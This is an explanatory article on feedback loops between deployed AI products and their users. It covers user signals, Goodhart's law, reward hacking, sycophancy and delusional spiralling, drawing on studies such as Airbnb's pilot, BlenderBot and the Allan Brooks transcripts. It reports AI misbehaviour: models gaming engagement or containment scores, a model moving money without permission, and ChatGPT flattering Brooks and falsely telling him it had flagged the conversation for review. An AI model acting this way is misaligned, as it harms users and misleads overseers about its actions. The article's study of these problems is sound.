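# Feedback loops between deployed AI products and their users

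## The parts of the loop between a product and its users

A feedback loop between an AI product and its users is a cycle in which the product's outputs change what users do, and what users do changes the product's later outputs. These products include general chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service bots, and most run on large language models, programs that write text piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next. Social networks, whose software ranks posts by how readers react, have an older version of the same loop. Users learn how to get what they want from a product, and its makers adjust it based on how users react. Both adjustments are usually sensible, but when the recorded reactions don't reflect what users needed, the makers build that error into the next version.

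### One exchange, followed round the loop

Suppose an online shop runs a support chatbot. A customer writes that her parcel hasn't arrived, although the tracking page shows it as delivered. The bot apologises, explains that couriers sometimes mark deliveries early, and suggests that she wait 48 hours. She thanks it and closes the window.

The shop's log now records a two-minute exchange about a delivery, with no rating and no transfer to staff. Nobody logs that the parcel never arrives. The shop counts the exchange as a success because it raises the containment rate, the share of customer-service contacts that end without reaching a member of staff.

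A month later, the shop's engineers gather the conversations that closed without a transfer and train the model to produce more answers like them. Or, without any retraining, a manager comparing two versions of the bot picks the one with the higher containment rate. Either way, the next version is slightly more likely to recommend waiting. The customer changes her behavior too. When another order goes missing, she types "speak to a person" before she describes the problem, or she reports the item as damaged because she has learned that damage claims bring up a refund form immediately. Her new wording goes into the log, which is used for the next round of training.

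Airbnb has built a loop of this kind in which its own support staff judge the system's output. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 40 human support agents handled more than 5,000 cases from customers in the United States. For each message, the system searched for relevant documents and drafted two replies. The agent marked which draft was better and by how much, whether they had adopted it and why, which documents were relevant, and what knowledge was missing. Human reviewers and a language model checked those marks against what the agent had sent. Airbnb then retrained its models on the filtered results and redeployed them. Updates took weeks instead of the three months required by the company's earlier offline procedure, and agents' adoption of the drafts rose by 4.5%.

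The model's performance depended a good deal on which of the agents' reactions the engineers used for training. When they trained on the drafts that agents had preferred, the model's helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its score for citing the right documents fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only the preferred drafts that agents had also adopted, meaning they were willing to send them to a customer, the helpfulness score was 0.718 and the citation score was 0.137.

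### What the log records

A user signal is any recorded reaction that someone uses to judge an output. Each signal is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what is wanted. Signals can be explicit ratings, by-products of ordinary behaviour, or figures a business keeps for its own reasons.

| Signal | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | A verdict on one answer at the moment of reading | People who did not click; errors that surface later |
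| Survey after a support chat | An overall impression | Customers who had already left |
| Follow-up message | A correction, a rephrased request, thanks | Users who gave up without writing |
| Kept edit or adopted draft | Someone found the output usable | Faults that nobody noticed |
| Retention, the share of users who come back within a set period | Habit or continuing need | Whether the visits did any good |
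| Containment rate | The contact ended without staff | Whether the problem ended too |

Explicit ratings are the easiest signals to interpret, but they are also the hardest to collect. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that 31% of users of BlenderBot, Meta's publicly deployed research chatbot, gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but only about 5% of the bot's messages received either. Ratings were even rarer in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a coding assistant used at work called Cider Chat. Its 372 users produced about 36,000 turns over nine weeks and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%.

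A missing rating means different things in different products. Crowdworkers who read a sample of BlenderBot's unrated messages judged 82.5% of them good, so a missing rating there was not a sign of failure. But *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) analyzed a customer-service chat and found that customers who left no rating had probably had worse experiences than those who did. A shop's average survey score would then overstate how satisfied its customers are overall.

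The Cider Chat researchers could look for implicit signs of satisfaction in about 67% of conversations, all those in which the user wrote more than once, whereas only 2% had thumbs ratings. But implicit feedback can be hard to detect accurately. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. They sorted the reactions into praise and several kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error with or without a correction, and asking for clarification. In the later turns of long conversations, more than half of the messages contained feedback, and very little of it was praise. A language model given the same sorting task found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

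Praise was also unreliable evidence of a good answer, even when it was sincere. In a larger sample, the requests that led to praise scored slightly higher for toxicity than requests picked at random. Liu and colleagues read these requests and found that users tended to praise the model for going along with improper ones.

Business metrics such as the containment rate don't have the problem of missing responses, since every contact either reaches a member of staff or does not. However, they measure the quality of individual answers less directly. A customer who gave up on finding her parcel counts the same in the containment rate as one who found it, and a return visit to the chatbot may mean that the previous visit failed.

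### Where a reaction takes effect

The fastest effects happen within a conversation. A language model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on the text it is given. If the customer answers that she has already asked the neighbours, her message joins that text and changes the next reply within seconds, without changing the weights. Many products also have a memory, a store of notes about the user that is added to later conversations, so one reaction can affect answers for weeks. These effects normally reach one person, but they still matter for sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad increase.

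Retraining changes the model's weights, so it affects everyone who uses the next version. The interval between updates has been shrinking, from three months at Airbnb to weeks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it is as little as five hours at Cursor, a maker of coding tools. Some researchers want to eliminate the interval. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) argues for training on ordinary conversations and predicts major gains from a deployed model that updates continually, although its experiments used a fixed dataset.

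Developers retrain models in two main ways. One is supervised fine-tuning, in which they pair requests with answers they consider good and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. The model learns to imitate these examples, so the result depends on which ones developers choose. If the shop builds its training set from chats that closed without a transfer, the model will imitate whatever those chats contain, including the advice to wait 48 hours.

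In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. Each answer receives a numerical score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Nobody has to supply an ideal answer, so the model can learn behaviour that no example contained. OpenAI combines rewards for several qualities, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the relative weights of these rewards affect how the trained model behaves.

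People cannot score millions of practice answers by hand, so developers often train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an output. Its prediction then serves as the score. In the usual recipe people compare two answers, A and B, and the reward model learns to assign them numbers r(A) and r(B) such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If answers A and B have equal scores, people are equally likely to prefer either, and a lead of 2 for A implies that they would prefer it in about 88% of comparisons. Yes-or-no reactions to single answers can also be used to train a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) found that comparisons gave a better reward model, but that the gap became marginal above 100,000 examples, which a product with many users can easily collect. With either kind of data, the score is an estimate of how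 people would react, and training will favour answers that the reward model overrates as well as answers that deserve their score.

User reactions also affect a product through the people who decide what to release. These people choose between candidate versions and edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product attaches to every conversation. They rely mainly on A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the measured results. If 10,000 customers get the shop's old bot, 10,000 get the new one, and the containment rates are 61% and 64%, it is reasonable to credit the new bot with the difference because the customers were assigned randomly. But containment may still be the wrong thing to measure, and a two-week test would miss a customer who stops buying in the third week.

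OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users after its own evaluations, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A GPT-4o update did well in one of these tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days in April 2025. A company that keeps releasing whichever candidate wins can produce drift, a gradual change over successive updates that nobody chose as a whole, even if no user reactions enter its training data.

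### Goodhart's law

Economists met this difficulty long before chatbots existed. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, helped show that the demand for money in Britain had a fairly stable relation to incomes and interest rates. The Bank used his work as one argument for lifting direct controls on bank lending. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of the breakdown to the policy change itself, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits with far more attractive interest rates. He had also noticed that, across developed countries, the relation that broke down most clearly was almost always the one for whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

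Goodhart's law, in the wording quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), is that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart made the point in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, identifies the paper as *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*. The more familiar version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, according to FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law*.

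As a slogan the law does not explain why the measure fails. *Embedded Agency* takes over a list of four mechanisms from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and the support bot can illustrate them all:

- Regressional: the proxy tracks the goal imperfectly, so the top scorers are partly lucky. Some of the shop's best-rated answers simply went to cheerful customers.
- Extremal: hard optimisation leaves the range in which the proxy worked. Among ordinary chats the shorter ones may well be the more efficient, but the shortest chats of all are brush-offs.
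- Causal: the proxy accompanies the goal without producing it. Customers with solved problems say thank you, and coaxing a thank-you out of the others solves nothing.
- Adversarial: someone with other aims works on the proxy. A contractor whom the shop pays per closed ticket has a reason to close tickets.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. If a few possible answers score very high but serve the customer very badly, a hard enough search for high scores will tend to find them.

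### Biased signals, exploiting models and changed users

Suppose the shop's containment rate rises from 60% to 70% over a year, while complaints about lost parcels stay the same. At least three things could have happened.

The signal may be biased. Perhaps the wait for a member of staff has grown, more people abandon the queue, and the log counts them as contained. In that case, the count has become an even worse measure of help than it already was, although neither the bot nor the customers' problems have changed. The remedy is to measure help differently, for instance by checking whether parcels or refunds arrived.

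The model may instead be exploiting the signal. Retraining may have favoured answers that end conversations, so the bot now gives final-sounding answers where it used to ask another question. This is reward hacking, in which a trained model scores well through behaviour its designers did not want. Unlike a biased signal, which can exist without training, reward hacking requires a process that selects outputs by their score. Engineers can test for it by giving the old and new versions the same requests and having someone judge the answers without seeing the scores.

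Or the users may have changed. Customers have learned that the bot handles address changes well and lost parcels badly, so they use it for address changes and telephone about lost parcels. Containment would have risen even if the shop had frozen the model in January. The shop could detect this user adaptation by comparing this year's requests with last year's.

The three often occur together and contribute to one another, which is one reason people confuse them. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases in Automated Decision-Making Systems*, sort loops by the part of the system that a decision feeds back into. A decision can alter who remains in the population, what those people are like, what the system observes about them, the outcome it was trying to predict, or the data for the next model. Their example of the first is a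 speech-recognition product that works poorly for non-native speakers. Those speakers stop using it, the new recordings come from native speakers, and the next model may serve non-native speakers even worse. In this example, a change in the users biases the signal, and retraining builds that bias into the model. Pagan and colleagues also distinguish a change in a person from a change in only their observable features. The customer who reports a lost parcel as damaged is an example of the second, since only the record of her problem changes.

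None of this requires that anyone intend it. The clearest demonstration comes from an experiment in which the chatbot's weights never changed. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, took 3.1 million BlenderBot messages and trained a classifier to predict whether the user would write back. The chatbot then drafted 20 candidate replies at each turn, and the researchers kept the one with the highest prediction. Controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5% and unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%, while human judges liked the results no better than the original chatbot's. Picking the most probable of the 20 drafts instead had no such effect, so the classifier was responsible. A different target changed the picture: when the researchers selected for joyful answers of at least five words, controversial replies fell to 8.5%. (A language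 model did this labelling; it agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 90% of the time.)

Pang and colleagues suggest that provocation may have drawn people into one more reply, although no part of the system was meant to provoke them. The chatbot produced drafts as it always had, the classifier estimated a probability, and the researchers were looking for a better chatbot. People sometimes game these systems on purpose, and Pagan and colleagues reserve the word "adversarial" for loops that involve such strategic behaviour. But a customer who types "speak to a person" is only trying to find her parcel, and the manager who ships the bot with the better containment rate may believe that it helps more people. "Manipulation" is therefore used here to mean influencing a person in ways that bypass or exploit their judgement, whether or not anyone intends to.

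## How users adapt to a model that stays the same

A product's behavior changes even when its model's weights stay fixed, because users change what they type as they learn what works. They also press buttons to influence what comes next, and in long conversations their beliefs can shift along with the chatbot's answers. This happens between updates, so the logs already reflect it when developers build the next version.

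### Learning how to ask

Most people learn to write prompts, the text they give a model, by trial and error. Someone who asks for a cover letter and gets a stiff one adds "less formal", likes the result better, and includes those words from the start in the next request. People also copy one another's prompts from tutorials and shared libraries. They learn in similar ways wherever software reacts to them. Users of social networks learn to post outrage if it gets likes, and callers to an automated helpline learn to ask for a person.

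A company can rarely tell from its own records how much this learning helps, because it replaces its models while users are still getting better at using them. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of user learning from that of a new model in an online experiment with 1,893 people. Each person had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts to get an image generator to reproduce a target image, which was one of 15. The researchers randomly gave people either OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which. The generator kept no memory of earlier attempts, so people could improve their results only by writing better prompts. They earned $4 for taking part and another $8 if their best image was in the top fifth.

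The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten images from it and averaging their similarity to the target. They measured similarity with CLIP, a neural network that turns each image into a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. The DALL-E 3 group scored 0.0164 higher, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer on average, and the gap widened over the ten attempts. The extra words contained as high a proportion of nouns and adjectives as the rest, which suggests that people were adding description rather than padding.

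The researchers then replayed the prompts. They ran everything that both groups had written through both generators, and so could fill in all four combinations of prompt and model. The gain from the upgrade splits into two parts:

total gain = [Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)] + [Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)],

where Q is the average similarity to the target. The first bracket is the effect of the better model and the second is the effect of people adapting to it.

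| Prompts written by people using | Gain when run on DALL-E 2 | Gain when run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 (baseline) | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.0020 (not distinguishable from zero) | 0.0164 |

The better model accounted for 51% of the improvement and the better prompts for nearly all the rest. The longer prompts helped little on the old model, apparently because it could not act on the extra detail. So people had learned what this particular generator could do, not just how to describe pictures better, and they had done it in under half an hour without training.

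The estimate for the prompts is less certain than the estimate for the model (p = 0.024, against less than one in a hundred million), and it comes from one task, one upgrade and one sitting. It may not carry over to chatbots. Jahani and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect that it would. In their mathematical model, θ is the capacity of the generator, s the user's skill and x the effort she puts into the prompt. Output quality is Q = 1 − e^(−θsx), and each unit of effort costs her k. She does best by choosing

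x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs),

which gives a quality of 1 − k/(θs). They take this to mean that a more capable model encourages people to put more effort into their prompts. But the formula implies that only while θs is below about 2.7 times k, when prompting is costly compared with what it achieves. Above that point a better model lets the user reach a higher quality with less effort. The theory is therefore compatible with prompts getting longer or shorter after an upgrade. People who were competing for a bonus wrote more; someone with an easy question for a chatbot may well write less.

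A third group in the experiment used DALL-E 3 in its default setting, where GPT-4 silently rewrites each prompt before the image generator receives it. The rewriting, which was meant to help, reduced DALL-E 3's advantage by 58% because GPT-4 often added details the user had not asked for or changed the meaning. A product team that automates the skill its users have been learning can make the product worse for them, at least when they want something specific.

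### Steering a system that learns

The people copying images were only trying to get the next picture right. Users of a product that personalises its output have another reason to adapt, because what they do now affects what they get later. Recommenders, the programs that choose songs, videos or posts based on a person's past behaviour, are the best-studied case.

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between naive and strategic users. A naive user responds to an item Z with the behaviour B that gives her the highest immediate payoff, U(Z, B). A strategic user maximises her expected total payoff over all future items, taking into account that her behaviour influences which items she will be shown. She might skip a song she enjoys to avoid a week of similar songs. Most recommenders are designed as if every user were naive, so they treat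 each like or skip as a measure of what the user thinks of that item.

A naive user's behaviour does not depend on what she believes about the algorithm, so if changing only those beliefs changes her behaviour, she is not naive. To test this, Cen and colleagues built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed the 657 whose data passed their checks. Everyone listened to songs the player chose at random, in two five-minute sessions. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half thought the study was about the music tastes of the general population. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no such information.

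People liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average if they believed that likes counted, and 6.4 if they believed that listening time counted. People who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than people who did not, skipped more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to give the algorithm more information.

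One objection is that telling people an algorithm tracks their likes is close to asking them for likes. Cen and colleagues respond that people told about listening time gave 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes than people given no information, even though their instructions did not mention likes. This only partly answers the objection, since any instruction about one signal could distract people from the others. The effect of promising recommendations is harder to dismiss because the promise did not point to any button. However, people who expected recommendations pressed more buttons whichever signal they had heard about, while the researchers had expected them to concentrate on the one that counted. This suggests that people do try to influence recommenders, but rely on habits from Spotify and similar services at least as much as on what they are told about the algorithm.

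In a survey afterwards, many people described doing this in everyday life. They used private browsing to keep a search from affecting their recommendations, or kept several accounts for different moods. One person gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk. Cen and colleagues estimated that about 47% of respondents steer their recommendations, but the figure is imprecise because they had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the results varied widely (the standard deviation was 19 percentage points).

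The data are hard to interpret because the same click can have opposite meanings. If a new recommender gets more likes than the old one, people may prefer its choices, or they may dislike most of them and click "like" more often on the few good ones to steer it in another direction. Likes gathered under one algorithm are also a poor guide to what people would do under another. Chatbots with a memory give users a similar reason to change their behavior to influence the system, but an experiment on songs cannot show how many do, or whether they praise answers they do not like.

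### When the conversation changes both sides

A chatbot also adjusts to its user, since each message becomes part of the input for its next reply. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when that input includes the results of the model's own earlier outputs. In one of their examples, a language model writes Twitter posts to get a lot of engagement. It receives its earlier posts and their engagement results, then writes a new version. Over successive rounds, the posts become more engaging but also more toxic. In another example, a program assigned to pay an invoice gets an error message because the account doesn't have enough money. It then moves money from another account without the owner's permission.

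In-context reward hacking occurs when a model pursues a goal more effectively as feedback accumulates in its input, and causes harm that nobody asked for in the process. No training takes place, so the effect disappears when the conversation ends. It also doesn't appear in tests that collect only one answer. The experiments that demonstrated it used simulated feedback, so they don't show how strong the effect is with live audiences. But a user's replies could have a similar effect. If she responds warmly to agreement and coolly to objections, the conversation fills with examples of agreement for the model to continue.

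The user changes too. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured this with a simple task that had right answers. They briefly showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces and asked whether the faces in each were more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. They then trained an image classifier on those 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new arrays as more sad.

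The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy (people had been right only 63% of the time). When an array gives little indication of which answer people will choose, a classifier does best by guessing the more common one. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training another version on random labels, 53% of them "sad", which then called every array sad. When they trained a version on accurate labels with the same slight majority of "sad", its bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

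Fifty new people then worked alongside the biased classifier for 300 trials. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's answer, and could change their minds. The answers they gave before seeing the classifier's started out unbiased, but by the last block of trials they were choosing "more sad" 61% of the time, having absorbed the bias and begun applying it to new faces by themselves. People who saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's showed no such shift. The figure reached 55% when the researchers presented the classifier's answers as a person's, and about the same level when they presented people's answers as an AI's. Both the classifier's consistency and people's trust in AI seem to have contributed to the shift.

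The influence was sometimes helpful. In another task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 percentage points to 13.5, and a biased one shifted their estimates to the right. The two algorithms influenced people equally strongly, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more, so they were not in a good position to notice when a system was misleading them.

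Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, which goes somewhat beyond what they tested. The bias passed from people to a classifier and then to other people, but nobody trained a second classifier on the second group's answers. The second group also ended up less biased than the classifier they had learned from, and it is unknown how long their bias lasted. A chatbot could make matters worse because its replies depend on what the person has just said, whereas this classifier gave everyone the same answer.

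### Spiralling without irrationality

Since 2025, journalists have reported on people who became convinced of outlandish things during long conversations with chatbots, for instance that they had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. Researchers call this delusional spiralling. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes a typical course in which a user brings up a grandiose or paranoid idea and the chatbot affirms it and helps to elaborate it, without the pushback a friend or therapist would give. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) attribute the escalation to chatbots' tendencies and human cognitive biases reinforcing each other in vulnerable users.

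Whether the human biases are necessary is a question that a simulation can address. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, replaced the person with an ideal reasoner who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She wants to know whether some statement H is true, say that vaccines are safe. It is true, but she begins at 50%. Each of the 100 rounds of the conversation has four steps:

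1. The user voices an opinion. She picks it at random according to her current belief, so if she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60% chance that she says so.
2. The bot looks up two facts. Each supports the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5.
3. The bot reports one fact. With probability π it is sycophantic and chooses the report that will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to make the report up. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
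4. The user updates her belief, on the assumption that the report is a randomly chosen true fact.

Each report shifts the user's odds by a factor of 1.5 toward either the falsehood or the truth. A stronger belief makes her more likely to voice the same opinion next time, which brings another confirming report. Once she has received 12 more reports for the falsehood than for the truth, she is over 99% sure of the falsehood, the level that Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral. This can happen even though these rules give the bot no view about vaccines and no plan to persuade anyone.

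The simulation ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π. With an impartial bot (π = 0), there were almost no catastrophic spirals. The rate was already significantly higher at π = 0.1, and it reached one half at π = 1, where every report depends only on what the user says, so she is as likely to end up certain of the falsehood as of the truth. A bot that made up reports without regard to her opinion caused fewer spirals at every level. False information therefore explains part of the result, and agreeing with the user adds to it.

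A natural remedy is to stop the bot from making things up, so in the next set of simulations it could only choose between its two true facts. Spirals became rarer, but they still increased with π. When the user voices the false opinion, an impartial bot gives her a fact that supports it 40% of the time. A sycophantic bot can do so whenever at least one of its two facts supports it, which happens with probability 1 − (3/5)², or 64%. As long as she voices that opinion, most of what she hears from the sycophantic bot will support it, even though every fact is true.

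This user is arguably not ideal, because she has a false picture of the bot. Chandra and colleagues therefore simulated an informed user, who knows exactly how the sycophantic bot chooses its reports and is unsure only how often it is sycophantic. She estimates π and the truth of H together. This helped her a great deal. When the bot was sycophantic most of the time, she soon noticed the pattern and discounted its reports, and the rate of spirals fell again from π = 0.6 upwards. Between 0.1 and 0.5, she still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial bot. A truthful but selective bot misled her more often than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

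Probability theory limits the remaining danger. A reasoner who has a correct picture of the bot and starts at even odds can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the values of π that she considers possible. For the naive user, the rate can be 50%. Knowing about sycophancy therefore removes most of the risk in this model, and for informed users the claim "even in ideal Bayesians" is about small percentages. Chandra and colleagues reply that a small percentage of a very large user base is still many people.

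Some of the model's other assumptions exaggerate the danger. For example, the simulated user gets information only from the bot and cannot phone a doctor. Other assumptions understate it, since real people get tired and lonely, and may enjoy agreement even when they recognise it. Chandra and colleagues cite research in which some users who detected flattery became more sceptical, while others accepted it as valid or even welcomed it. The simulation shows that agreement alone can produce a spiral in someone with no cognitive failings, but it does not estimate how often this happens to real users.

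### The Brooks transcripts

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness according to Fortune (2025), spent about three weeks in conversations with ChatGPT that left him believing he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. The transcripts run to more than a million words. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed them with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

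Adler applied classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had developed to detect this kind of behaviour. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique, according to the news report *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. Those rates are higher than the 50% to 70% that Chandra and colleagues quote for the sycophancy of leading models, but the figures measure different things.

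In the simulation, an informed user can easily detect such a high rate. Brooks did come to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him, but he carried on. When he asked whether it was telling the truth, he was consulting the same source he had begun to doubt. Later, once he had realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know, and the chatbot repeatedly told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT has no such function.

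Brooks had got out with the help of a different chatbot, Google's Gemini. According to a New York Times article excerpted by Longreads (2025), Gemini received the whole story in a single message, whereas ChatGPT had built it up with Brooks piece by piece. This fits Pan and colleagues' findings on accumulating input. Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, made a similar point in the same article, saying that chatbots can have trouble recognising that they have wandered into absurdity in long conversations. Tests have begun to take conversation length into account. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes an audit that used 20-turn conversations and compared the chat apps people use with the programming interfaces most researchers test.

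A single case cannot show how common spirals are or establish what caused this one. Adler's figures include no comparison with ordinary conversations, where a high rate of agreement might be normal and harmless. OpenAI could also have changed ChatGPT during those weeks, so the case does not isolate the effect of conversation on a fixed model the way a simulation can. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, which collects such cases, has documented almost 300. But people come forward to it because something went wrong, and nobody knows how many others had similar conversations and dismissed them.

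When Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff, they sent him instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him, and later advised him to give bad answers a thumbs-down. For most of the episode he would have had no reason to do so, because he believed the answers were right.

### What ends up in the logs

The logs that engineers use to build the next version of a model contain requests that people have already adapted to the current one. Judging by the replay experiment, a team that tested DALL-E 3 on prompts from DALL-E 2 users would have seen about half of the improvement that people achieved once they had adapted. Testing on logged requests may therefore undervalue a model that is better in ways users have not yet learned to use. The logs also contain few requests for things that users have given up asking for.

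Some users leave. Suppose 1,000 people start using a chatbot, and each asks one question a month. Six hundred want help with programming, where the chatbot succeeds 90% of the time, and 400 want help with benefit claims, where it succeeds 40% of the time. Half of those who get a bad answer never return. The model and the way people ask questions stay the same.

| | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|
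| Programming users | 600 | 464 |
| Benefit-claim users | 400 | 67 |
| Share of requests about benefits | 40% | 13% |
| Success rate in the log | 70% | 84% |

The recorded success rate has risen by 14 percentage points because most of the people the chatbot served badly have stopped using it. In general, a need's share of the log is proportional to the number of people with that need who stay. Collecting more data does not help, since a million such users would give the same percentages. If an engineer trains the next version on the sixth month's requests, the training data will contain few benefit claims, so that version may improve least where improvement is most needed. Pagan and colleagues describe a version of the same problem in a speech-recognition product that loses its non-native speakers.

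Continued use doesn't show that a product is serving someone well. Brooks kept using the model for three weeks and exchanged more than a million words with it. If an ordinary conversation is 500 words long, his counts as much as 2,000 others in any dataset that weights people by how much text they generate.

Outside researchers usually see an even more selective sample. The Washington Post analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations and found that people mostly wanted advice and companionship, not help with productivity, according to a summary on Slashdot. The newspaper could read these conversations only because users had created links to share them. People probably share conversations about their feelings at a different rate from requests to fix a spreadsheet, so the sample cannot show how common either is among users who shared nothing.

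## What thumbs-up ratings and return visits reward

Most people who return to a chatbot may do so because it helps them, so Allan Brooks's case does not show that retention is a bad proxy for benefit in general. To find out how well thumbs-up ratings and return visits track benefit, researchers have to measure outcomes that the logs don't record, such as whether users are willing to repair a conflict or how lonely they feel after a month.

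### The case for trusting users

OpenAI defends return visits as a measure of usefulness in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025). The company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as evidence that they find ChatGPT useful enough to return to. OpenAI expects people whom ChatGPT helps to want it to do more for them and to keep subscribing, so it sees its goals as aligned with theirs.

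People usually rate an answer before they see its consequences, but they decide whether to return after at least some of those consequences have arrived. Someone who gets bad tax advice from a chatbot in January and a fine in March can stop using it in April. People are also likely to think harder about renewing a subscription than about giving a thumbs-up, because renewing costs money.

A related argument is that users are better judges of answers than paid raters, the people developers hire to compare them. A rater sees one exchange and has to guess what the user wanted, while the user knows whether the code ran or whether she had already tried restarting the router, and has to live with the result. In Airbnb's pilot, too, whether support agents were willing to send a draft was in some ways a better guide for training than whether they preferred it. Second-guessing users can also backfire,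 as it did when GPT-4 rewrote people's image prompts. A rater who marks down an encouraging answer as flattery may be imposing her own taste on someone who needed encouragement before an interview.

All of this depends on people being able to tell when an answer has served them well.

### Advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested that ability on personal conflicts, where nobody can look up the right answer. They began by measuring how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. Four of the models were proprietary, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The other seven, from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen, were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. A language model sorted the answers, and the endorsement rate was

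endorsing answers / (endorsing answers + disapproving answers),

which leaves out answers that took no explicit position.

On about 3,000 everyday requests for advice, people had endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the models' rate was on average 48% higher. The next test used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers decide who was wrong. Readers had decided against the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. When users described harmful, dishonest or illegal acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on some work, the models endorsed 47% of the acts.

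The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This appears to be an average of differences in percentage points, because a percentage increase from the Reddit readers' 0% can't be calculated. The Reddit result is also weaker evidence of sycophancy than it sounds, because the readers had condemned every writer in the set. Any mistaken verdict therefore counts as an endorsement, and a model choosing between the two verdicts at random would score 50%. The everyday requests are better evidence, because there the models were more approving than people who had answered the same questions.

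Cheng, Lee and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in the 2025 preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read an answer that either took their side or agreed with the readers' verdict. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot had two versions, both running on GPT-4o. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

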